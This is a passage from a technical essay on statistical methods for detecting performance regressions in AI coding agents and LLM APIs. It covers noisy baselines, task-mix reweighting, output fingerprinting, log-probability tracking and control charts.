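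Neither calculation quite fits the tracker, because both treat every run as a new task, while MarginLab reuses a fixed set. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same 500 tasks, scores typically varied by about 0.7 times as much as the formula predicts. If that ratio held here, and the baseline came from the same tasks, the drop would be about 2.1 standard errors even after allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. But 655 runs are only about 13 days of testing, and the SWE-bench co-author pointed out that overloaded servers can affect the scores. If overload lowers a whole day's results at once, the effective sample is smaller than 655. (Another commenter objected that customers suffer from overloaded servers too, so a tracker ought to count the effect.) The January figures are therefore weak evidence of a decline. Comparing the results task by task and grouping them by day would have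 been more informative than either calculation.

Anthropic did introduce a fault in the Claude Code harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January, according to a reply in the discussion by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team. The fault doesn't explain much of the monthly figure unless it was severe. The tracker would have made at most 150 runs in those three days, and they would have had to score about 17 points lower than usual, or around 40%, to pull the average of all 655 runs down by 4 points. Shihipar did not say how much harm the fault did. The alarm may have been partly right, but the fault does not make its calculation sound.

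### What a noisy baseline costs

Treating a measured baseline as exact makes false alarms more common. If the old score comes from n_old runs and the new one from n_new, and nothing has changed, the true standard error of the difference is larger than the assumed one by a factor of

√(1 + n_new/n_old).

A test that is supposed to have a 5% false-alarm rate then has these rates instead:

| Size of the baseline | Actual false-alarm rate |
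|---|---|
| 12 times the new sample | 6% |
| 4 times the new sample | 8% |
| Equal to the new sample | 17% |
| A quarter of the new sample | 38% |
| A tenth of the new sample | 55% |

The lower rows describe a team that measures its baseline briefly and then collects new results for months. The error the team assumes shrinks as results come in, but the error in the baseline stays the same. With enough new data, almost any unchanged agent will seem to have drifted.

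Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare new patients with a survival curve from past patients. In simulations, *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests* found that the past group should be at least 12 times as large as the new one to keep the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test below 6%, which agrees with the table's first row. Treating the reference as fixed makes a trial seem to need far fewer patients, which tempts researchers to ignore the error. *Threshold‐crossing*, a paper on such trials, gives an example in which a trial with two groups needs about 800 patients to detect a small benefit. The standard sample-size formula gives only about 200 if the old treatment's result is treated as a known number, but most of that saving is false unless the number really is known.

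A team can correct the false-alarm rate by accounting for sampling error in both the baseline and the new results, provided it knows how large the old sample was. *Two-sample survival tests based on control arm summary statistics* does this for medical trials whose original data are no longer accessible, using only the old sample size and the published survival curve. For pass rates, the team needs only the number of passes and the number of attempts, so it can run a proper test if the baseline was stored as "380 of 655" but not if it was stored as "58%".

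*AgentAssay* also treats both pass rates as estimates. It reports a decline only if the difference is significant and the observed drop is at least δ, the smallest decline the team cares about. The second condition avoids alarms over trivial changes, but it conflicts with the paper's claim that, with enough runs, the rule can detect a true drop of exactly δ with any power the team chooses, such as 80%. When the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop is smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule misses about half of such declines no matter how many runs the team makes. To catch a five-point decline reliably, a team would have to set δ below five points.

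Including the baseline's error prevents false alarms, but it doesn't recover the lost sensitivity. Suppose the baseline comes from 655 runs and the team then tests the present agent a million times. The new score is practically exact, but the old one still has a standard error of 1.9 points. An observed difference must therefore exceed about 3.8 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level, and more runs of the present agent can't lower that threshold. A true drop of 3.8 points would pass it only half the time, and 80% power requires a true drop of about 5.4 points. More runs of the old version would improve the sensitivity, but they are impossible if that version is no longer available.

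An error in the baseline also affects every later comparison. A baseline from 655 runs has about a 15% chance of being at least 2 points too high. If it is, the agent will tend to score below it week after week, and ten poor weeks will look like ten separate confirmations of a decline when they all reflect one lucky baseline measurement. A baseline that is too low hides a real decline for as long as the team uses it.

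This is a reason to spend more on the baseline than on any later test. Suppose a team plans M comparisons with the same baseline and wants the most precise comparisons for a given total number of runs. It should minimize 1/n_old + 1/n_new while holding n_old + M × n_new fixed, and the solution is

n_old = √M × n_new.

For a year of weekly tests with 350 runs each, the baseline should therefore have about √52 × 350 ≈ 2,500 runs. The team has to do these runs at the start, before it has any reason to suspect a decline.

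### Baselines from an unusually good or bad period

An unusually high score is usually partly luck, so the next score tends to be lower. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is always 58%, and a team runs 350 tasks a week for ten weeks. Each weekly score has a standard error of 2.6 points. The best of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so if the team uses its best week as the baseline, that baseline will be about 62%. The following week's score will probably be about four points lower. A test that treats the 62% as exact will report a significant decline about one time in three.

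Teams can make this choice unintentionally. A developer may test five equally good versions on 300 tasks, release the one with the highest score and keep that score as its baseline. That score will be about 3 points too high on average. As with tasks chosen by their results, the developer can correct this by running the chosen version again and using only the new results.

If the old version is gone, the team can at least estimate how much of a high score was luck. Let r be the share of the variation between weeks that comes from real changes in the agent. The best guess for a week's true pass rate is then

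average + r × (observed score − average).

If real quality varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance error has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, then r = 1²/(1² + 2.6²) ≈ 0.13. A week that scored 5 points above average was probably only about 0.6 points better than average. This estimate depends on knowing how much the agent's quality really varies, which usually requires a long record.

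People can make the same error when they rely on memory. A commenter in the MarginLab discussion suggested that users treat their best results as normal and see anything less as a decline. Another, who runs a consumer AI product, recalled announcing improvements before they had gone live and hearing users praise the return of the "missing" performance. Expectation probably explains much of that praise, but a repair that did nothing can also seem to work because people complain most after a bad run, and an unchanged agent will usually do better next time.

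Somebody in the same discussion asked whether MarginLab had started its chart on 8 January because scores were high that day. Others replied that testing probably began then, which would make the start date harmless. Choosing the date after seeing the scores would bias the comparison, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that happened. Publishing the baseline, with its dates and number of runs, before the later results come in would remove the doubt.

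Even when the baseline is sound, a publicized drop is likely to be overstated. Over 655 runs, MarginLab's method labels a drop significant only if it exceeds 3.8 points. If the true drop is 2 points, the tracker will detect it less than a fifth of the time, and whenever it does, it will report a drop at least 1.9 times as large as the real one. Readers who hear of a tracker only when it raises an alarm will therefore overestimate the decline.

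A baseline from a bad period causes the opposite error. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort (the setting for how much the model thinks) on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug also made the agent lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 6 April, while both problems were present, a user in another discussion on frontpage pointed out that MarginLab's tracker listed the agent's status as "Nominal".

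The tracker had little chance of detecting the bug, since a benchmark run doesn't normally sit idle for an hour. The lower effort should have affected the tracker's tasks, but Anthropic had found only a slight loss in its own tests, possibly too small for the tracker to detect. The date of the baseline matters too. Opus 4.6 came out in February with high effort, so a baseline from that month would show the agent before the change. A baseline from mid-March would already include the lower effort, and the tracker would have treated the worse agent as normal and later reported the repair as an improvement.

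Anthropic also found that a system-prompt change, in place from 16 to 20 April, lowered scores by 3% on one of its evaluations. At 50 runs a day, MarginLab would have collected about 200 runs in those four days. Even with an exact baseline, a drop measured over 200 runs has to reach about 7 points to be significant, so a "Nominal" reading would have been weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### When the tasks have changed

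A baseline that is accurate for the tasks it was measured on may still be the wrong comparison for later tasks. If the later tasks are harder, for example, the pass rate falls even if the agent has not changed.

If the team knows the pass rate for each kind of task, it can correct for such a shift by calculating how the present agent would do on the old mix. Suppose hard tasks have gone from a fifth of the total to half, and the agent has also declined slightly. Each overall rate in the table is a weighted average, such as 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%:

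| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Old mix (a fifth hard) | New mix (half hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| This year's agent | 88% | 36% | 77.6% | 62% |

The team recorded a fall from 80% to 62%. Reweighting this year's results to the old mix, which reflects the work the agent used to do, gives 77.6%, so only 2.4 of the 18 points are due to the agent. Comparing the two agents on the new mix, which reflects the work customers give the agent now, gives a decline of 3 points, because the agent lost more on hard tasks and the new mix has more of them.

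To reweight to the old mix, the team needs only last year's overall pass rate and the share of each kind of task, not last year's separate scores for easy and hard tasks. If it stored the overall pass rate without the shares, it can't make the correction.

A changed set of tasks misled many people in April 2026. BridgeMind, which runs an AI hallucination benchmark called BridgeBench, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026), the researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the earlier test had 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change seemed to come from a single result that nobody had repeated. (The two earlier figures, 83.3% and 87.6%, presumably reflect different ways of scoring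 the same tasks.) If the later scores are comparable, the 24 added tasks averaged about 64%, so they were harder. The benchmark was therefore poor evidence of a decline, but six shared tasks are also too few to show that the model had stayed the same.

Restricting the comparison to shared tasks works only if there are enough of them. *Claude Code EAP Report* compares one user's work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 across 41 projects, of which only 10 involved both models. Weighting can't show how Opus 4.6 would have done on a project the user gave only to Opus 4.5. The 937 Opus 4.6 tasks also came from just 13 days, so an easy stretch of work or the novelty of a new model could have affected all of them.

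Even where the kinds of task overlap, a few results may get a lot of weight. Suppose half of the old tasks were hard, but only 10 of the 300 new ones are. Those ten results determine half of the reweighted score. At a pass rate of 40%, their standard error is 15 points, which gives the whole score a standard error of nearly 8 points. Running additional hard tasks would be quicker than waiting for customers to send them.

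Reweighting also assumes that tasks with the same label are equally difficult on both dates. The developer who recalled the premature announcements described how this can fail. Users say they are repeating the same task, but their program has grown for a month, and larger programs are harder to change. If the team labels both requests "bug fix", reweighting won't correct for the difference. Labels based on what the agent did are worse. Suppose a team calls a task hard when the agent needs more than 20 turns. If the agent gets worse and starts to take 25 turns on easy tasks, those tasks move into the hard group, and the team wrongly attributes the agent's decline to a change in the workload.

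The mix of tasks can also change because the agent has declined. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, and the pass rate on them falls from 40% to 20%. Customers notice and do most of the hard work themselves, until only a tenth of the agent's tasks are hard. Its overall pass rate rises from 65% to 83%, although it has become much worse at hard tasks. Reweighting to the old mix gives 55% and reveals the decline. But it still understates the decline if customers kept the hardest tasks for themselves, because the agent's remaining hard tasks are easier than those in the baseline. A probe set avoids this because customers don't choose its tasks.

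### Many small losses

Comparing each version with the one just before it keeps the tasks, servers and grader as similar as possible, but small losses can add up unnoticed, even without a non-inferiority margin that allows them. Suppose each of five updates lowers an agent's pass rate by 2 points, taking it from 58% to 48%. With 655 runs of each version on separate tasks, a test has only about an 11% chance of detecting each drop, so there is roughly an even chance that all five go undetected. A test of the fifth update against the original version, with the same number of runs, would detect the 10-point drop about 95% of the time.

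Adding up the five measured changes is less precise than the direct comparison. If the team makes fresh runs of both versions for each comparison, each measured change has an independent error of 2.7 points, so their total has an error of √5 × 2.7 ≈ 6 points. The direct comparison has an error of only 2.7 points.

The remedy is therefore to keep one fixed early reference as well. Basedash, a data-analysis software company, stores a pinned baseline for each model, and its test program automatically compares every run with that baseline. Basedash's *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression* explains that the company stopped relying on its leaderboard because scores from different weeks meant little once the set of tasks had changed. The program also prints the smallest change it could have detected, so that readers don't mistake "no reliable change" for proof that nothing has changed.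 But a separate baseline for each model can't reveal a decline from one model to the next, so at least one reference has to stay in place when the model changes.

Trackers that use only a recent baseline are more likely to miss a slow decline. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* (2026) listed 75 detectors for 25 models on 8 November 2026. Each had at least ten days of scores, and none had raised an alarm. This is some evidence against a sudden recent decline, but a model that had been getting slightly worse every month could also have triggered no alarm, because its recent baseline would have fallen too.

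A fixed baseline can become misleading as it ages, because conditions may change even if the agent doesn't. *Evaluation by simulation of clinical trial designs for evaluation of treatment* examined this problem for treatments during outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever. Some of its simulated trials gave every patient the new drug and compared their survival with an assumed historical rate of 50%. If survival without the drug had actually risen to 75%, these trials were more likely than trials with an untreated group to make useless drugs look effective. If it had fallen to 35%, they almost never showed a benefit. Trials with an untreated group were less affected by changes over time, because survival changed in both groups.

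For an agent, the old version serves as the untreated group, and the team reruns it from time to time on the reference tasks. If its score has fallen from 58% to 53%, and the gap is too large for chance, something other than the new version caused the drop, such as a slower server or a stricter grader. The team can then compare the new version with 53% instead of 58%, as long as it also keeps the original figure. Replacing the reference after every such check would create another chain of small comparisons.

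## Detecting a changed model without grading its answers

Graded tests are expensive for what they detect, as MarginLab's daily runs of Claude Code showed. A cheaper approach tests only whether a model's output has changed. The team sends a service the same prompts on two dates, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one unchanged source. Because the answers don't need grading, almost any prompt works, even a single letter.

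Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the team has to summarize the text in a way that keeps the differences without too much noise. Dima and colleagues measured features such as sentiment in every text and compared the two samples one feature at a time. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each sample that falls below each value and finds the largest gap. Testing many features makes a false positive more likely, so they divided the significance threshold by the number of features. With ten features, a p-value has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

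### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues compare the texts of answers from two sources, which can be a service and a model's published weights, or one service on two dates. In their main experiments, the model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 per source, and cut them off at 50 tokens. They set the temperature to 1 so that the answers would show the model's whole range, not just its most likely continuation.

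The test then needs a measure of how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a *kernel*. Gao and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt position by position and count the matches. This measure is crude, because one extra word near the start misaligns everything after it, but it gives credit for partial matches.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) combines these similarities. If S is the average similarity between two different answers to the same prompt, then

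MMD = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new).

Suppose two old answers match at 60% of positions on average, two new answers at 68%, and an old and a new answer at 56%. The MMD is 0.60 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.16. If the model had not changed, an old and a new answer would be about as similar as two old ones, and the MMD would be close to zero.

A *permutation test* estimates how often chance alone would produce an MMD of at least 0.16. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the tester shuffles them at random and recalculates the MMD many times. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.16 or more, the p-value is 0.01. A customer who has only stored answers has to shuffle, but someone who can still run the old model can instead draw new pairs of samples from it, which may give the test more power.

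With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a bias in word choice that lets software recognize the text later.) It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A probe therefore does not have to involve the skill that an update was meant to change.

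A summer 2024 audit of Llama services flagged 11 of 31. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, since either is a normal way to run the model. Checking each service cost less than $1. Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The audit did not follow services over time, so it shows that undisclosed differences were common in 2024, but not how often a service changed.

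### A rank-based test

Comparing text position by position can exaggerate a trivial difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. The MMD test flagged the service every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged it only 21% of the time.

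A rank-based test sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the service and collects one answer to each. It also collects 100 answers to each prompt from the original model, run on a local computer. It scores each answer by how far down the original model's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens tend to be, then ranks the service's answer among the 100 local ones. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks across all the prompts should be evenly spread. On general chat prompts, this test detected 4-bit copies of three models more often than the MMD test did. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, neither test's detection rate was much higher than its false-alarm rate. The rank-based test requires the original weights, so customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT can't use it.

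### Log-probability tracking

A model picks each token at random from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities, called *log-probabilities*, for the top 5 to 20 candidates. They contain much more information than the answer. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "yes" from 50% to 45%. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 1,560 answers from each version, whereas a single request can show that the log-probability has fallen from −0.69 to −0.80, apart from some noise.

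An unchanged model returns slightly different log-probabilities each time, mainly because of rounding on the server. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce this noise by averaging. They repeatedly send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output. For each candidate token, they average the log-probability separately over the older and newer requests. Their test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two averages across all candidate tokens.

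To measure how small a change log-probability tracking can detect, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise, in amounts from tiny to large. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and the MMD test 0.670. A graded comparison on 100 algebra questions, which looked for accuracy changes on each question instead of in the average, scored 0.878. Its confidence interval overlaps with that of log-probability tracking, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over grading is cost. Sending each prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 for log-probability tracking, $146 for the MMD test and $332 for the algebra questions.

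Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 *endpoints* (each is one model as offered by one provider) for more than four months. They had no independent record of when a model had changed, so they set a strict threshold. Each hour, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 samples and reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The first condition filters out small shifts, and the second avoids false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy. The statistic uses natural logarithms, so a value of 1.0 means that a typical candidate's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. In their laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but a monitor with this threshold would probably miss many changes that small.

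They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates differed too. The endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had 1 suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of tracking. Those run by the other eight providers had 36 in 33.1 years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A change on an endpoint run by Chutes looks harmless. The text of the candidate tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

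Few services allow this kind of monitoring. Only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request from its GPT-4.1 models there, which makes each request more expensive.

### Inputs on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same researchers, describes a way to get similar sensitivity from the answers alone. The method looks for what the paper calls *border inputs*, prompts on which the model's top two candidates for the first token are tied.

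A model gives each candidate a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. With two candidates whose scores differ by g, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

Suppose the two candidates are tied, so each has a 50% chance, and a small update then gives one of them a lead of 0.03. At a temperature of 1, that candidate's probability rises to 50.7%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 95%, and a few answers are enough to suggest that something has changed. But if one candidate already led by 1 and its lead grew to 1.03, the model at this low temperature would give the same answer virtually every time, both before and after the update.

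The general result follows from the signal-to-noise ratio. If an update changes the gap by a small amount d, the squared ratio for one answer is p(1 − p) × d²/T². For a border input, where there is a tie, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. For any other input, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth of 1/T², and the ratio falls to zero. At low temperatures, therefore, only border inputs are useful for detecting a small change.

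This theory assumes a small change in the weights, independent answers and tied candidates that are equally likely to win. Felicio found that rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though they should almost never occur otherwise. Rounding can also settle a near-tie differently on a new type of chip, so new hardware may change how often each candidate wins, just as a model update would. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many endpoints don't behave as the theory predicts at a temperature of exactly zero, perhaps because their software treats that setting as a special case.

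To find border inputs, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five border inputs 50 times each to make a baseline. Each later check samples the same five inputs three times each, 15 requests in total, and measures how far each answer's share has moved from the baseline. One input would not be enough, because an unchanged model with two equally likely answers would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five inputs in only about one check in 1,000.

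On altered copies of nine small models, the method had an AUC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that uses only the answers cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88. Setting up the baseline costs less than half a cent on the cheap endpoints studied.

They also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 changes that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size.

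The search for border inputs succeeded on 78% of 131 endpoints, but all 131 had an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, would not have qualified. The method also fails when a model reasons before it answers and the service hides the reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too. This happened with two endpoints at Amazon. Many coding agents use expensive reasoning models, so the success rate may be lower for them.

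### Favourite numbers and other fingerprints

Models asked to choose at random pick some options more often than others, and this pattern can serve as a fingerprint even for expensive closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. It runs each prompt 1,000 times to build a reference and 50 times in each later check, then compares the counts with a chi-squared test. For example, if a model used to pick 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers and now picks it in 25 of 50, the p-value for that prompt is about 0.003.

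The evaluation covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and replaced each in turn with every other. For the four models in the cost study, over 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 requests, and a check cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The method was designed to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, but a customer can use it to detect drift by recording the reference early. Every substitution swapped one whole model for another, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a small update.

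A smaller check has higher error rates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprints 165 models from single-token answers. With about 120 requests and a threshold chosen to make the false-alarm and miss rates equal, both were 10.6%. A team that ran such a check daily would get a false alarm about every nine days.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests per check and turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure the distance between the old and new answers, again with a permutation test. In controlled trials with hourly checks, the method detected a new model family, a new version, different server software and 8-bit quantization at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, as evidence accumulated from one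 check to the next.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a service secretly answers only some requests with another model. It uses the original model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. It then adjusts one temperature for the whole batch to allow for ordinary differences in configuration, and counts the answers that remain very surprising.

| Method | Access needed | New requests per check | Smallest change detected |
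|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 250 | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
| Rank-based test | Answers and the original weights | 100 | 4-bit quantization; it missed most 8-bit copies |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 10 in the laboratory, 24 in the field | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | First token of the answer | 15 | One step of fine-tuning |
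| Favourite choices | Answers | 250 | Replacement by a model from the same family |
| Distance between meanings | Answers | 800 | Temperature lowered from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 checks |
| *API-TAIL* | Answers and the original weights | 200 | Another model answering a tenth of requests, in most cases |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the researchers tested different changes on different models. Some changes also have no natural ranking by size. For example, a single step of fine-tuning barely changes the weights, while lowering the temperature changes only how the service chooses among the candidates.

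### A changed output may be just as good

None of these tests measures whether the new answers are worse. In December 2025, the monitor run by Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider. The alarm was correct, but nothing in the account suggests that the answers became less useful.

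*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) distinguishes two standards for a compressed model. The looser one requires its benchmark accuracy to stay within the original's run-to-run variation. The stricter one requires that the two models could agree on at least 99% of tokens if their random choices were matched as closely as possible. Some models met the looser standard at about 3.3 bits per weight, but the stricter one took 5 to 6 bits. Between those levels, a provider could compress a model enough to change its output noticeably without lowering its benchmark scores.

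Comparing outputs can reveal a changed model even when it agrees with the original on 99% of tokens. If the disagreements were independent, only about 13% of 200-token answers would match completely (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Unchanged benchmark scores don't prove that the compression is harmless, as the bad tool calls of Jang and colleagues' 4-bit Gemma agent showed.

The size of a change is only a rough guide to its effect on accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of Llama services and reference models with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference. In several cases, the MMD was large even though both sources had almost the same accuracy, often because both were nearly always wrong but in different ways. The comparison also ignored which source was more accurate, so a large MMD could accompany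 either an improvement or a decline.

Calibrating a test on harmless changes might prevent needless alarms. *API-TAIL* did this with settings that honest providers use, such as different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words. It raised each test's threshold until none of these settings triggered it too often. At those thresholds, the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing lost all their power. With 200 requests, neither could detect a service that used another model for a tenth of them.

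*API-TAIL* kept a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 such cases, but one of its failures shows that successive releases can be hard to tell apart once a test allows for normal differences in settings. In that case, which used default settings and longer answers, the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, as served by its own developer. The power was zero when the older model answered a tenth of requests and only 7% when it answered a quarter.

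Ignoring such settings may also be a mistake for someone who cares about quality. A provider may legitimately change the default system prompt, but the change can still make an agent worse. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same, and they note that the test cannot determine the cause. A customer who suspects a decline would want to know about a change to either the model or its settings.

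### Faults the probes do not reach

A probe can also miss a real decline because its answers stay the same. Three faults were behind the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026. Anthropic found that they affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API that programmers use to reach the model, so a probe that tested the model directly through the API would have missed all three.

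Claude Code set the lower reasoning effort in each request it sent. A monitor that sent its own requests to the API would have used its own setting, so its results would not have changed. The harmful system prompt instruction, which limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls, appeared only in Claude Code's requests. The third fault removed earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle, and a request containing only "x" has no earlier reasoning to remove.

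Sending the probes through the harness would help with some of this. A new system prompt changes the model's input, so it can change the distribution of answers, and lower effort should make the reasoning shorter. But this would normally still miss the idle-session fault, and it would cost much more. If the harness adds 20,000 tokens of instructions to every request, 250 requests cost $20 at Claude Opus 5.5's normal input price, compared with a few cents for the bare questions.

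Long tasks are hard to cover too. An agent can fail because it loses track of something it read 50 steps ago, and a one-token answer to a one-token prompt doesn't test for that. A fault in the model's weights will usually affect short answers as well, but short probes are likely to miss a fault that arises only when the context is long or when the harness compacts it. Chauvin and colleagues also mention that a provider could make a model stop writing sooner during busy periods. One-token probes would miss this because it would shorten answers without changing the first token.

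A provider could also deliberately hide a change by recognizing the probe and answering it from a stored copy. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to a provider's reputation makes this unattractive. The rank-based test uses ordinary user prompts, which are harder to recognize than a lone "x".

### A cheap trigger for expensive tests

Chauvin and colleagues accept that their method can't explain a change, and propose using it to decide when to investigate further. This can save a lot of money. At the $2–3 per run that MarginLab's developer estimated, a graded test that runs 300 tasks once each costs $600–900, so running it every week for a year would cost roughly $31,000–47,000. If a team instead ran it once a quarter and after each alarm from a cheap monitor, a year with one alarm would require five graded tests, costing $3,000–4,500.

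An alarm also dates the change, which helps a team that grades only a few results a day. One day's results may be too few to show a decline, but if the output changed on 12 May, for example, the team can pool the results from before that date and compare them with the pooled results from after it. This is fairer than choosing the dividing date by looking for the biggest drop in scores.

The trigger is useful only if the team already has a graded baseline, since the old version may be gone by the time the trigger fires. The team therefore still needs to run a large graded test at the start, even though the monitor itself requires no grading.

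The field studies of log-probability tracking and border inputs did not grade the endpoints' work before and after the changes they found, so how many alarms will turn out to be declines in quality is unknown. An alarm is a reason to run a graded test, but not yet a reason to expect a bad result. For an agent, the absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because the monitor may never have tested the agent's harness. The quarterly tests in the example should therefore go ahead even when there is no alarm, and should use the same harness and default settings as the customers do.

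## Watching continuously for a change

The more often a team tests its agent, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Suppose a team tests an unchanged agent every day, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly if the team tests a running total instead of each day separately, because consecutive tests share most of their data. Over 30 daily tests, the chance is then roughly 28%, but it keeps growing, and a team that goes on testing an unchanged agent will eventually get a significant result. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using 1,000 sequences of passes and failures. A standard bound had the intended 10% error rate when they checked it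 once, but soon exceeded that rate when they rechecked it as results came in.

The problem is just as large with real graders. Li had a model grader repeatedly rescore its fixed anchors, and ran a test on the most recent scores after each new score. Li describes this repeated testing as standard industry practice. It raised false alarms on 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset.

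Dividing the allowed error among the tests prevents this, but makes real declines harder to detect. With 30 daily tests, each gets a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. An agent that used to pass 58% of its 50 daily tasks would then trigger an alarm only on a day when it passed 36% or less. If its true pass rate fell to 50%, that would happen on only about 3% of days, leaving a 37% chance of no alarm in the whole 30 days.

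### Control charts

Factories have long had to detect lasting changes without stopping work for every bad day. Walter Shewhart proposed the first *control chart* in 1924, according to Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020), in *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance*. It plots each new result and raises an alarm when one falls outside the limits

μ ± 3σ,

where μ is the normal average and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Statisticians judge such a chart by its *average run length*, the average number of observations before it raises an alarm. This should be long while nothing has changed and short afterwards. With normally distributed results, three-sigma limits give a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per observation, or an average run length of about 370.

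For an agent that passes 58% of 50 daily tasks, σ is about 7 points and the limits are 37% and 79%. The chart would detect a drop to 20% at once, but it evaluates each day separately. Ten days in a row at 50% would be strong evidence of a decline, because their average would be 3.6 standard errors below the baseline, yet none of those days would cross the limit.

Two later charts combine results from different days. The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) is

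zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁,

where xₙ is today's result and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's result has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and so on. The limits settle at μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where the team chooses L to set the average run length. For this agent, L = 2.938 gives limits of about 51% and 65%.

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up shortfalls:

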